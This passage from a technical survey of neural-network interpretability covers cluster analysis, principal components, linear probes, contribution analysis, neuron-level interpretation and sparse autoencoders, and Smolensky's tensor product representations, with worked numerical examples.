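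Bullinaria then clustered 72 individual words containing the letter "i". The resulting tree appeared to separate the long sound of "pint" clearly from the short sound of "hit", but some words were on the wrong side. It grouped "give" with "gibe", which has the long sound, and "pint" with "tint", which has the short one. Words ending in "-ind" were also in the wrong group. The tree reflected the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel before it, but not the exceptions, which the network pronounced correctly. An analyst who took the two branches for the network's two categories would have wrongly predicted that it mispronounced "give".

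The averages were misleading here too, because a tidy tree of averages can hide a poor fit to the individual cases. When Bullinaria clustered words containing "a" or "o" together with the averages for their sounds, the averages for "o" seemed to lie closer to one another than to the words they summarised.

The difficulty arose partly because the distances were all rather similar. Among the 65 averages, the mean distance was 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and among the "i" words it was 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Distances tend to be similar in spaces with many dimensions, because each distance adds up differences on hundreds of units, and large and small differences balance. Bullinaria concluded that clustering such points "doesn't make much sense anyway". This may be too harsh, because the averages did have some structure. If 300 units took independent values spread evenly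 between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the distances would be only about 3% of the mean, whereas among the averages it was 15%. But the margins were small, and a clustering algorithm always joins the nearest pair, even when the next pair is almost as near. The exceptions still fell in the wrong clusters in a smaller network with only 30 hidden units.

The more basic reason is that output units respond to weighted sums, not to distances. In the four-word example, "eat" (0.2, 0.9) and "see" (0.1, 0.7) were only 0.22 apart. Suppose an output unit has a weight of 20 from each hidden unit and a threshold of 19, which it subtracts from the sum. For "eat", 20 × 1.1 − 19 = 3, which gives an output of 0.95. For "see", 20 × 0.8 − 19 = −3, which gives 0.05. "Cat" and "dog" both give 0.73. With a cut-off at one half, the unit groups "eat" with "cat" and "dog" and leaves "see" on its own, although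 "eat" is about five times as far from "cat" as from "see".

This unit responds only to the sum of the two activations. "Eat" and "see" lie close together but have different sums, while "cat" and "dog" have exactly the same sum. The large weights also matter, because with weights of 2 instead of 20, no threshold could make the outputs for "eat" and "see" differ by more than 0.15. Close neighbours therefore tend to have similar outputs when the weights are small, which helps to explain why cluster trees are so often sensible. Whether a small distance matters depends on the outgoing weights, and Bullinaria later examined these by projecting the hidden vectors onto them.

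### Different distances with the same output

The distances between activation vectors can also change without affecting what the network does. A simple example uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which are common in modern networks. A ReLU outputs its summed input if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has two inputs, each connected to its own ReLU, with weights of 1 and 2 and no biases. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) then give the activation vectors A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 2) and D = (1, 2). A is 1 from B and 2 from C, so cluster analysis pairs A with B, and C with D.

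Now multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 4, and its bias too if it has one, and divide its outgoing weight by 4. A ReLU's output grows in proportion to its sum, so the unit's activation is always four times what it was, and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the change exactly. If the outgoing weights were 3 and 1, the output for D was 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. It is now 0.75 × 4 + 1 × 2, which is also 5. The network gives the same output as before for every possible input, but the clusters have changed:

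| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Vectors A, B, C, D** | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) | (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2), (4, 2) |
| **Distance A to B, and C to D** | 1 | 4 |
| **Distance A to C, and B to D** | 2 | 2 |
| **Pairs** | AB and CD | AC and BD |
| **Outputs for A, B, C, D** | 0, 3, 2, 5 | 0, 3, 2, 5 |

Sigmoid units, such as Elman's and Bullinaria's, can't be rescaled like this, because multiplying a unit's summed input by four doesn't multiply its activation by four. But copying a unit has the same effect on distances. If 16 identical copies replace the first unit, each with a sixteenth of its outgoing weight, the network's output stays the same. The squared difference on that unit now counts 16 times, so distances along it are again four times as long.

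Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied a broad class of weight changes that leave the function of a network with one hidden layer unchanged. They proved that these changes affect the hidden activations only by scaling, duplicating or adding units, or by undoing one of these operations. An added unit can respond to anything if its outgoing weight is 0. The more spare units a network has, the more the distances between its hidden activations can vary while its function stays fixed.

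They also trained small ReLU networks on exclusive-or from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions in two families. For each network, they tabulated how similar the hidden vectors were for every pair of inputs. The tables of the two families were almost uncorrelated. They then took a network from one family, added a unit with an outgoing weight of 0, duplicated it and rescaled both copies. This made the network's table resemble that of the other family without changing the network's function.

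Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give another example from linear networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. The task was to report where each of several items belongs in a hierarchy. They chose weights that solve the task perfectly and for which the items' hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant, although nothing in the task corresponds to one. Requiring the network to be accurate on new inputs or resistant to noise in its inputs would not exclude such a solution.

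Training is unlikely to produce a pattern like the elephant by accident, and some requirements limit which distances a network can have. Braun and colleagues found that networks whose outputs must withstand random changes to the weights have little freedom left, and their distances have to reflect the task. Theiss and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the solution with the smallest weights leaves only one possible set of distances, in which each unit counts according to its contribution to the output.

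In the small ReLU network, rescaling a unit leaves the product of its incoming and outgoing weights unchanged, and for a fixed product, the sum of their squares is smallest when the two weights are equal. At that minimum, the first unit's weights are both √3, or about 1.73, because their product is 3, and the second unit's are both √2, or about 1.41, because their product is 2. A is then 1.41 from C and 1.73 from B, so the pairs are AC and BD, whereas the original weights gave the other pairing. AC and BD are also the pairs with the most similar outputs, since the outputs of A and C differ by 2 and those of A and B differ by 3.

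An analyst usually doesn't know how closely training has approached such a solution, but can remove the effect of rescaling by multiplying each activation by its outgoing weight before measuring distances. For the first unit's response to B, this gives 1 × 3 = 3 with the original weights and 4 × 0.75 = 3 after the change, so the distances, and therefore the clusters, are the same in both versions of the network.

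## Finding the directions that matter: principal components, readout weights and single units

An output unit responds to movement along one direction in activation space and is unaffected by movement at right angles to it. Vector analysis therefore describes activation vectors by their positions along a few directions, and the results depend heavily on how the analyst chooses them.

### Directions of greatest variance

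Principal component analysis picks the directions along which the vectors differ most. It starts from the covariance matrix, which has one row and one column for each hidden unit. The entry for units i and j is

S_ij = Σ (h_i − m_i)(h_j − m_j),

where h_i is the activation of unit i, m_i is its mean, and the sum runs over all the recorded vectors. (Many programs also divide by the number of vectors, which changes neither the directions nor the percentages.) The entries on the diagonal measure how much each unit varies. An entry off the diagonal is positive if two units tend to rise together, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

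The clustering example had the vectors (0.9, 0.1) for "cat", (0.8, 0.2) for "dog", (0.2, 0.9) for "eat" and (0.1, 0.7) for "see". The two units have means of 0.5 and 0.475, and the matrix is

```
  0.50   −0.45
 −0.45    0.45
```

Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes its direction. The principal components are the eigenvectors of S, the directions that S scales without turning, so that Sv = λv. The scaling factor λ, called the eigenvalue, equals the sum of the squared deviations from the mean along v. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction of greatest variance, and the others follow in order of decreasing variance, all at right angles to one another. Here the first component is (0.73, −0.69), with an eigenvalue of 0.925, and the second is (0.69, 0.73), with an eigenvalue of 0.023. The first accounts for 97.6% of the variance and the second for 2.4%.

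An analyst with hundreds of units would normally keep the large components and drop the small ones. To see what that can cost, take the output unit from the previous section, which had a weight of 20 from each hidden unit and a threshold of 19:

| Word | Component 1 | Component 2 | Output | Output without component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| dog | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
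| eat | −0.51 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| see | −0.45 | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The first component separates the nouns from the verbs. The second accounts for 92% of the squared distance between "eat" and "see", and the output unit's weights point less than two degrees away from it. Dropping the second component loses only 2.4% of the variance but removes the only large distinction this unit makes. A component's effect on the output depends on the outgoing weights as well as on its variance.

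Variance also depends on the scale of each unit. In the small ReLU network of the previous section, the second unit had 80% of the variance. Rescaling the first unit gave it 80% instead, which rotated the first principal component by 90 degrees without changing any output.

### Grammar as a path through state space

Principal components are still useful for finding structure that a cluster tree does not show. Elman used them in the 1991 study because a tree shows which states are similar but little about how the network moves from one to the next. The network had 70 recurrent hidden units and predicted the next word in sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict well, it had to remember that "boys" was plural until the main verb, "feed", despite the singular noun and verb in between. It also had to learn that "chases", which normally needs an object after it, already had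 one here.

After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the training sentences through the network, and computed the principal components of the recorded vectors. Plotting a component against position in the sentence gives a trajectory. The second component marked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. On this component, the trajectories for "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" started at different points and came together after the main verb. The trajectories for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" stayed apart throughout the relative clause and converged at the main verb.

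The timing is the best evidence that training shaped this structure. An untrained recurrent network also retains traces of earlier words, but it loses them gradually, whatever words come next. Elman's network kept the difference across three identical words and dropped it when agreement no longer depended on it. Testing an untrained network as a control would still have been useful.

Verbs that require an object, verbs that allow one and verbs that exclude one lay at different places in the plane of components 1 and 3, and component 4 separated nouns from verbs. In the plane of components 1 and 11, a relative clause traced roughly the same path as a main clause, but shifted to one side. A second relative clause inside the first was shifted again, so the size of the shift encoded the depth of embedding. A plot of only the two or three largest components would not have shown this.

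On the other hand, 70 components can be paired in 2,415 ways, and an analyst who looks through many plots will find some that seem meaningful by luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation here, because Elman reported that all sentences of the same grammatical form showed the pattern for relative clauses, and three of the four sentences in the published plots were new to the network. The plots were also consistent with the network's limits. The encoding of depth degraded after about three levels. Predictions worsened most in sentences with clauses nested in the middle, where agreement depends on the level, and less in sentences such as "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", where each clause is finished before the next begins. The network's states differed between levels even in sentences of this second kind, where correct predictions did not require it.

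### When the variance is spread out

The method worked less well on the reading network with 300 hidden units. Bullinaria found that the first three components of its activations held 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so a three-dimensional plot leaves out about three quarters of it. A smaller network with 30 hidden units was only a little better, with 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%. In the larger network, two components were enough to separate the average vectors for vowels, consonants and silent letters. For individual words, they put exceptions such as "give" on the wrong side, as the cluster tree had.

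Multidimensional scaling makes a map by placing the points in two or three dimensions and shifting them step by step until the order of the distances between them, from shortest to longest, matches the original order as closely as possible. The process can get stuck in a poor arrangement, so analysts run it from several starting positions. For the averaged letter sounds, the distances in a two-dimensional map had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the original distances, against 0.56 for the first two principal components. For individual words, the correlation was 0.90 for the map and 0.83 for the components. The map of individual words put many of the exceptional words in the wrong clusters, but at the edges, near the words they sounded like. With more words, the match was weaker, and words that were close in activation space were often far apart on the map.

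A better map of the distances could not have solved the problem, because the distances were a poor guide to the pronunciations. Neither method uses information about what the network does with its activations.

### Directions fitted to labels

If the analyst knows which outputs belong to which vectors, this information can guide the search. Discriminant analysis splits the covariance matrix S into a part W for the variation within groups and a part B for the variation between them. It then looks for the direction v that maximises the share of the variation lying between the groups,

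(vᵀBv) / (vᵀSv).

The share is 1 if each group's members all fall at one point along v, and 0 if the groups have the same mean. For Bullinaria's 160 points, it was 1 even with random groups.

The four-word example shows how easily this happens. There are seven ways to split four words into two groups, and a straight line can make six of them, including the meaningless split of "cat" and "eat" from "dog" and "see". It can't separate "dog" from the rest, because "dog" lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. If a third hidden unit moved "dog" out of the plane, all seven splits would be possible. In 300 dimensions, the analyst has 300 weights to choose and only 160 conditions to meet.

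For two groups assigned at random, the expected share is the number of units divided by one less than the number of points, as long as there are more points than units. With 300 units, the 511 vectors from the training words should therefore give 300/510, or 0.59, which is close to the 0.61 that Bullinaria measured. Random groups would thus be expected to produce well over half of the 0.98 found for the real groups.

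Bullinaria generated 14,766 words and non-words with the two sounds to see whether more data would help. The share fell to 0.83, and more than 6,000 items lay in a range where the groups overlapped, although the network distinguished them. Discriminant analysis favours compact groups, but the network can separate the sounds without them. Once a point is well on the correct side of an output unit's threshold, the sigmoid function is nearly flat, so moving the point further hardly changes the output.

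An iterative correction then turned the direction until it classified every item correctly, but the items nearest the border were not the ones for which the network's own output was uncertain. The same procedure also separated random groups, with a share of 0.49. (These were presumably groups of the 511 training vectors, because random labels for 14,766 points would leave even the best direction with a share of about 0.02.) In the network with 30 hidden units, the procedure could no longer separate random groups, because the surplus units that had supplied enough irrelevant variation to fit almost any grouping were gone.

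Researchers now fit such directions to the activations of language models and call them linear probes. A probe is in effect a single new output unit, trained on labelled activation vectors to detect, say, whether a word is a noun. Testing it on new examples guards against the crudest overfitting, but a flexible probe can also memorise which words are nouns and recognise them when they recur. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring this with control tasks, which follow the same logic as Bullinaria's random groups. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, so the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is a better measure of structure than its accuracy on the real task alone.

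Even a probe that passes this test shows only that a weighted sum can extract the information. The corrected direction was still the wrong one, even though the reading network contained the distinction between the two sounds and this direction extracted it from all 14,766 items.

### The network's own directions

In a network with one hidden layer and one output unit per sound, training sets the directions that matter, so there is no need to search for them. The weights into each output unit form a vector, which gives that unit's readout direction. Projecting the activation vector onto it and subtracting the unit's threshold gives the sum that the unit passes through its sigmoid. If the sum is positive, the unit's output is above 0.5. Bullinaria found that the reading network's 38 readout directions were nearly perpendicular, with a mean angle of 84°. The network could therefore adjust its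 response for one sound with little effect on the others.

The discriminant analysis had been trying to find the difference between the network's directions for short and long "i". That difference made an angle of 113° with the direction from discriminant analysis, which is equivalent to 67° because the sign of a discriminant direction is arbitrary, and 63° with the corrected direction. Two random directions in 300 dimensions would almost always be within ten degrees of perpendicular, so the fitted directions matched it better than chance. But only about 15% and 21% of their squared length lay along the network's own direction. With 30 hidden units, the angles shrank to 24° and 3°, and the shares rose to 83% and more than 99%. A fitted direction is thus more trustworthy in a network with little spare room, but large networks usually have more.

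The 300-unit network separated the two sounds completely along its own direction, but the between-group share there was only 0.72. Both fitted directions had scored higher on the 14,766 items (0.83 and 0.73), as had the direction fitted to the training words (0.98). An analyst who chose the highest-scoring direction would therefore have rejected the one the network uses.

Readout directions also explained results that cluster trees could not. The words closest to the border between the two sounds were mostly exceptions such as "pint", regular words such as "hive" that have irregular relatives, and words with two pronunciations such as "wind". Bullinaria then damaged the network by shrinking all its weights and thresholds by the same factor. The hidden activations moved towards 0.5, and the projections drifted in parallel towards a common point far on the negative side. The words nearest the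 border crossed it first, so the damaged network mispronounced rare exceptions before regular words and tended to give the exceptions regular pronunciations. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make similar errors.

This simplicity depends on the hidden layer feeding the outputs directly. In a deep network, later layers transform the activations before they reach the output, in ways that vary with the input. Researchers at Anthropic approximate the missing readout directions with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that gives how much each later number changes when each activation changes slightly. The lens averages these matrices over many positions in many texts to produce one linear map from a layer's activations to the words those activations make more likely. The average can fit poorly when positions differ greatly. Ayonrinde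 and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the lens by clustering the activations and fitting a separate Jacobian to each cluster. When they recombine these Jacobians with learned weights, the main effect is to discard the clusters that give poor readouts.

### Contributions instead of activations

A readout direction combines all the hidden units into one number. To see which units are responsible for that number, one can leave the products of weight and activation separate. Sanger introduced this as contribution analysis in 1989. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, define the contribution of unit j to output k for input i as

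c_ijk = w_jk · a_ij · 2t_ki,

where w_jk is the outgoing weight, a_ij the activation and t_ki the correct output, which is either 0.5 or −0.5. The last factor is therefore 1 or −1, and a positive contribution always pushes the output towards the correct answer. A large activation contributes little through a small weight, and a large weight contributes little from a unit that is nearly silent.

We can apply principal component analysis to the contributions instead of the activations. In the small ReLU network, the outgoing weights were 3 and 1. Ignoring the sign factor, the first unit contributes 0 or 3 and the second contributes 0 or 2, so the first unit accounts for 69% of the variance. The rescaling that rotated the principal components of the activations by 90 degrees does not change these figures.

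Shultz and Elman needed the method for networks trained with cascade-correlation, an algorithm that adds one hidden unit at a time and connects the inputs and every hidden unit directly to the outputs. Much of the computation bypasses any given hidden layer, so an analysis of hidden activations alone would miss it. One task was to compare the sum or the product of two numbers with a third. Separately trained networks recruited different numbers of hidden units, but the components of their contributions reflected the same distinctions between "greater", "less" and "equal", and between adding and multiplying.

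The hardest of their tasks was to decide which of two interlocking spirals a point lies on. The components showed that the networks treated opposite points alike, but not how they distinguished the spirals. This was partly because the sign factor builds the correct answer into the data. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane dropped the sign factor because a network has no access to the correct answer while it computes.

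The second fault they found was that the earlier analysis used the correlation matrix, which rescales every contribution to the same variance. If a contribution is a fixed weight times a varying activation, this rescaling divides out the weight and removes the information that contribution analysis was meant to add. Using the covariance matrix instead separated the spirals. The component with the most variance, 40.7%, followed the point's horizontal position. The second and fourth components, with 20.7% and 9.8%, together placed all but 22 of the 194 points on the correct spiral. So even after weighting by the outgoing connections, the largest component was not the one that distinguished the spirals. The network has to represent a point's position before it can classify the point, and the position varies more than the answer does.

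### Single units as axes

All these methods look for new directions because individual units seemed hard to interpret, but some networks can be interpreted unit by unit. In *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?*, Berkeley describes work with Michael Dawson and others on a network that judged 576 simple logical arguments. It had ten hidden "value units", whose activation is highest for one particular input sum and falls off on either side. The researchers plotted each unit's activation for every argument as a dot on a line, with random vertical scatter to keep the dots from covering one another. The dots often fell into separate bands, and the researchers then looked for input features shared by all the arguments in a band.

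Hidden unit 8 had three bands of 192 arguments each. Its mean activation was 0.03 when the first premise had the form "A or B", 0.11 for "if A then B", and 0.82 for "not both A and B", so the unit had evidently specialised in the logical connective. Most units were harder to interpret. Unit 3, for example, was close to zero for 456 arguments that had no feature in common, and its other bands reflected combinations of several features. The bands were more informative when all ten units were considered together, because every valid argument of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination. The features behind that combination nearly matched the textbook rule, except that the network did not check whether B was negated in the same way in the premise and the conclusion. The training examples never required this check.

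The connective was easy to find because two of the input units already encoded it. Bands also raise the same doubt as clusters. Whether later units respond to the gap between 0.03 and 0.11 depends on the weights leading out of unit 8, which the plot does not show. Berkeley adds that the method was designed for value units, so it is unlikely to help much with ordinary sigmoid networks.

Single units looked harder to interpret in larger networks. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron, the usual word for a hidden unit in this literature, an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition. A space with n axes has only n mutually perpendicular directions but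 a great many that are nearly perpendicular, so a network could store more concepts than it has units, with some interference between them. The meaningful directions would then be combinations of units.

Sparse autoencoders try to recover such directions without labels. The autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of features,

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where W_enc and the two b terms are trainable and g is usually a ReLU. A second set of weights then rebuilds x from f. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most features at zero, so each vector becomes a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Unlike principal components, these directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be many more of them than hidden units. The result is only an approximation of the network, and the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild has no interpretation.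 One concept may also split into several features. Researchers have to train a new autoencoder whenever they want to study another layer or model, and, as Heap and colleagues showed with random networks, features that are easy to describe may owe nothing to learning.

### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using subject-verb agreement, which Elman had also studied. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B pairs of sentence beginnings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how strongly its output favoured "are" over "is". They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation affects the model's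 preference for "are". In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient of an output sum with respect to a hidden unit's activation is that unit's outgoing weight, so this score is similar to Sanger's contribution.

They then kept only the highest-scoring neurons and fixed all the others at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost completely, and fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. Sparse autoencoder features did no better for the same number of components.

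Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because many of them treated the entries of a transformer layer's output vector as "neurons". The layer produces that vector by mixing its neurons' activations through another set of weights. Arora and colleagues found that using the output entries required about 100 times as many components as using the activations themselves. They suggest that training may align useful distinctions with individual hidden units because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden activation separately, so rotating the axes before applying it would change the result. The entries of the output vector don't pass through such a function, so its axes are no more natural than any others.

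Agreement is a single, fairly simple task, but Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) made a much broader claim. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, and about 7% more had two related jobs. Cammarata helped publish the original evidence for superposition but now thinks it was misread. On this account, a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs all grew out of one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Architectural faults had made the last layer of InceptionV1 hard to interpret, and after they were corrected, at least 99% of its neurons were easy to interpret.

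The 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor ignores, as Cammarata acknowledges. It's also easier to find what a list of examples has in common than to predict the next one. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore tested descriptions of neurons on new text. A second model, given only the description, distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The researchers concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

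Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined the effects of neurons' outgoing weights. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it a textbook case of polysemanticity, but in both cases its output makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, but this result makes the older examples, which recorded only what neurons respond to, much weaker evidence of polysemanticity.

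A network can be hard to describe even if each of its neurons is easy to describe, because it may use very many of them. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the test on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them, to stay within the same error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. By this measure, Elman's problem of taking in the whole state at once has grown with the models, whichever axes one uses.

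Not everyone has accepted the change of view. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, wrote in August that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes a distinction that could reconcile the two sides. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read, because there is more need to save room there. She does not expect it among the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. This fits the finding of Arora and colleagues that hidden activations have natural axes and layer outputs do not. It would also mean that sparse autoencoders are suited to studying the residual stream, while neurons can be studied individually.

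In practice, the choice also depends on what the analyst already has, such as labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion study of open models, used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because a fitted direction can combine evidence from the whole layer, it detects better than selected neurons, even where it explains the network less well, as in Bullinaria's network.

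## Adding and subtracting activation vectors

If the activation vector for a complex thing is the sum of vectors for its parts, an analyst can isolate a part by subtraction. At a 1984 debate on connectionism, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee in this way, by subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee. Smolensky worked through the suggestion with an imaginary network whose units stand for simple features (1 means active):

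| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The remainder represents coffee as it appears in a cup. It includes curved sides, which come from the cup, and contact with porcelain, which involves both the coffee and the cup. Subtracting the can from a can of ground coffee would leave a different remainder, perhaps with the burnt smell but without the liquid. The coffee vector therefore changes with its context, even though the word "coffee" stays the same. Smolensky says that these vectors have a family resemblance, and that their common features make the network treat coffee similarly in different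 contexts.

Any two vectors have a difference, so finding one is not evidence that the first vector contains it as a part. The subtraction is informative if the difference also works with other vectors, for example if adding it to the vector for an empty glass gives something close to the vector for a glass of coffee.

### Binding fillers to roles

A plain sum of word vectors loses word order, so "Andy loves Betty" and "Betty loves Andy" have the same sum. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn used such pairs to challenge connectionism. People who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other, a regularity called systematicity, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could explain it only by implementing a system of symbols.

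In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky proposed an alternative, the tensor product representation. It describes a structure as a set of roles, such as lover and loved, and fillers, such as Andy and Betty. Each role and filler has its own vector. The tensor product of a filler and a role multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The sum of the tensor products for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole structure.

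Let Andy be (2, 1) and Betty (1, 3), and let the lover role be (1, 1) and the loved role (1, −1). "Andy loves Betty", leaving out the verb, is then

```
Andy as lover     Betty as loved     Sum
   2   2              1  −1          3   1
   1   1              3  −3          4  −2
```

A network could hold this sum in four units with activations of 3, 1, 4 and −2. "Betty loves Andy" gives 3, −1, 4 and 2, so the two thoughts now have different vectors.

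To find out who the lover is, we multiply each row of the sum by the lover role vector, entry by entry, and add the products. The first row gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 and the second gives 4 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 2. Dividing both by the squared length of the role vector, which is 2, gives (2, 1), the vector for Andy. The same steps with the loved role give (2, 6) before dividing and (1, 3) after, which is the vector for Betty.

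The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are perpendicular. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) also gives this condition. If the loved role were (1, 0), the same steps would return (2.5, 2.5) for the lover, which is Andy plus half of Betty. Multiplying by (0, 1) instead would still recover Andy, because (0, 1) is perpendicular to the new loved role. Exact recovery is possible in this way whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

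The binding problem is how to keep track of which filler has which role, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents tensor products as a principled solution. A network could also have a separate concept for every pairing of a word with a position in a sentence, but *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that this would take far too many concepts. With 10,000 words and 20 positions, the network would need 200,000 concepts, whereas tensor products build all the pairings from 10,020 vectors.

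### Can an absent part have effects?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, an article first published in 1990, denied that tensor products explain systematicity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of systematicity must show why anyone who can think that Andy loves Betty is bound to be able to think that Betty loves Andy.
2. The classical theory explains this through parts that have effects. A written sentence about Andy cannot be on the page unless the word "Andy" is there too. If thoughts are like sentences, mental processes can pick out that part and put it in another position.
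3. A tensor product can be present without its parts. The activations 3, 1, 4 and −2 can occur when no units anywhere have the activations 2 and 1.
4. Something that is absent cannot cause anything.
5. The parts of a tensor product therefore cannot cause what the network does, and cannot explain systematicity as the parts of a sentence can.

Smolensky could insist that the parts really are present. But then the network would be a classical symbol system built out of units, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had said it would have to be. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, argued that the solution still did not work.

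Smolensky had meanwhile published a sixty-seven-page reply, as McLaughlin (1997) remarked in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. In the reply, Smolensky compared the parts of a tensor product to the notes of a chord, which a listener can tell apart even though they combine into a single sound wave. He also argued that we need the parts to explain why a network's weights work.

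The four units above illustrate the second point. To turn "Andy loves Betty" into "Betty loves Andy", a network only has to copy the first and third activations and reverse the sign of the other two. These weights swap any two names, including names the network has never received, because the sign change turns the lover role (1, 1) into the loved role (1, −1) and vice versa. We can see this only if we describe the state in terms of roles. Yet the network never computes the vector for either name, (2, 1) or (1, 3). Fodor and McLaughlin could accept all of this and answer that it is a mathematical fact about the vectors, not a cause.

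For someone analysing a network, this disagreement matters less than it seems. The analyst can add (−1, −1, 2, 2) to the four activations, which replaces Andy with Betty as the lover, and check whether the network then behaves as if Betty loved herself. If it does, the part affects the output, even if no group of units holds it separately.

The demand for a guarantee is harder to meet, because nothing forces networks to use tensor products. Hadley rejected the argument, and doubted that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's if the objection were sound. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, questioned whether the parts have to be explicitly present. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended Smolensky's claim to have a non-classical explanation. None of these arguments could establish whether ordinary training produces such parts.

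### Tensor products in trained networks

In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) looked for these representations in recurrent networks that nobody had designed to use fillers and roles. They first guessed what the roles were, such as each item's position counted from the left. They then searched for the filler vectors, role vectors and final linear transformation that together came closest to the recorded activation vectors.

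They first trained networks on sequences of one to six digits. An encoder turned each sequence into a vector of 60 activations, and a decoder produced the answer from that vector. To test a guess about the roles, they replaced the encoder with its tensor product approximation and ran the original decoder without retraining it. The table gives the share of sequences that the decoder still got right, averaged over five networks for each task. The interleaving task was to take digits alternately from the left and right ends.

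| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

A sum of digits bound to positions could therefore replace the recurrent encoder almost perfectly for copying. Using both positions has an advantage because it allows 21 roles instead of 6 and can reproduce either of the simpler schemes. But extra roles alone do not produce a good fit. When McCoy and colleagues defined each digit's role by its two neighbours, which allows more than 100 roles, the scheme scored only 0.28 on copying.

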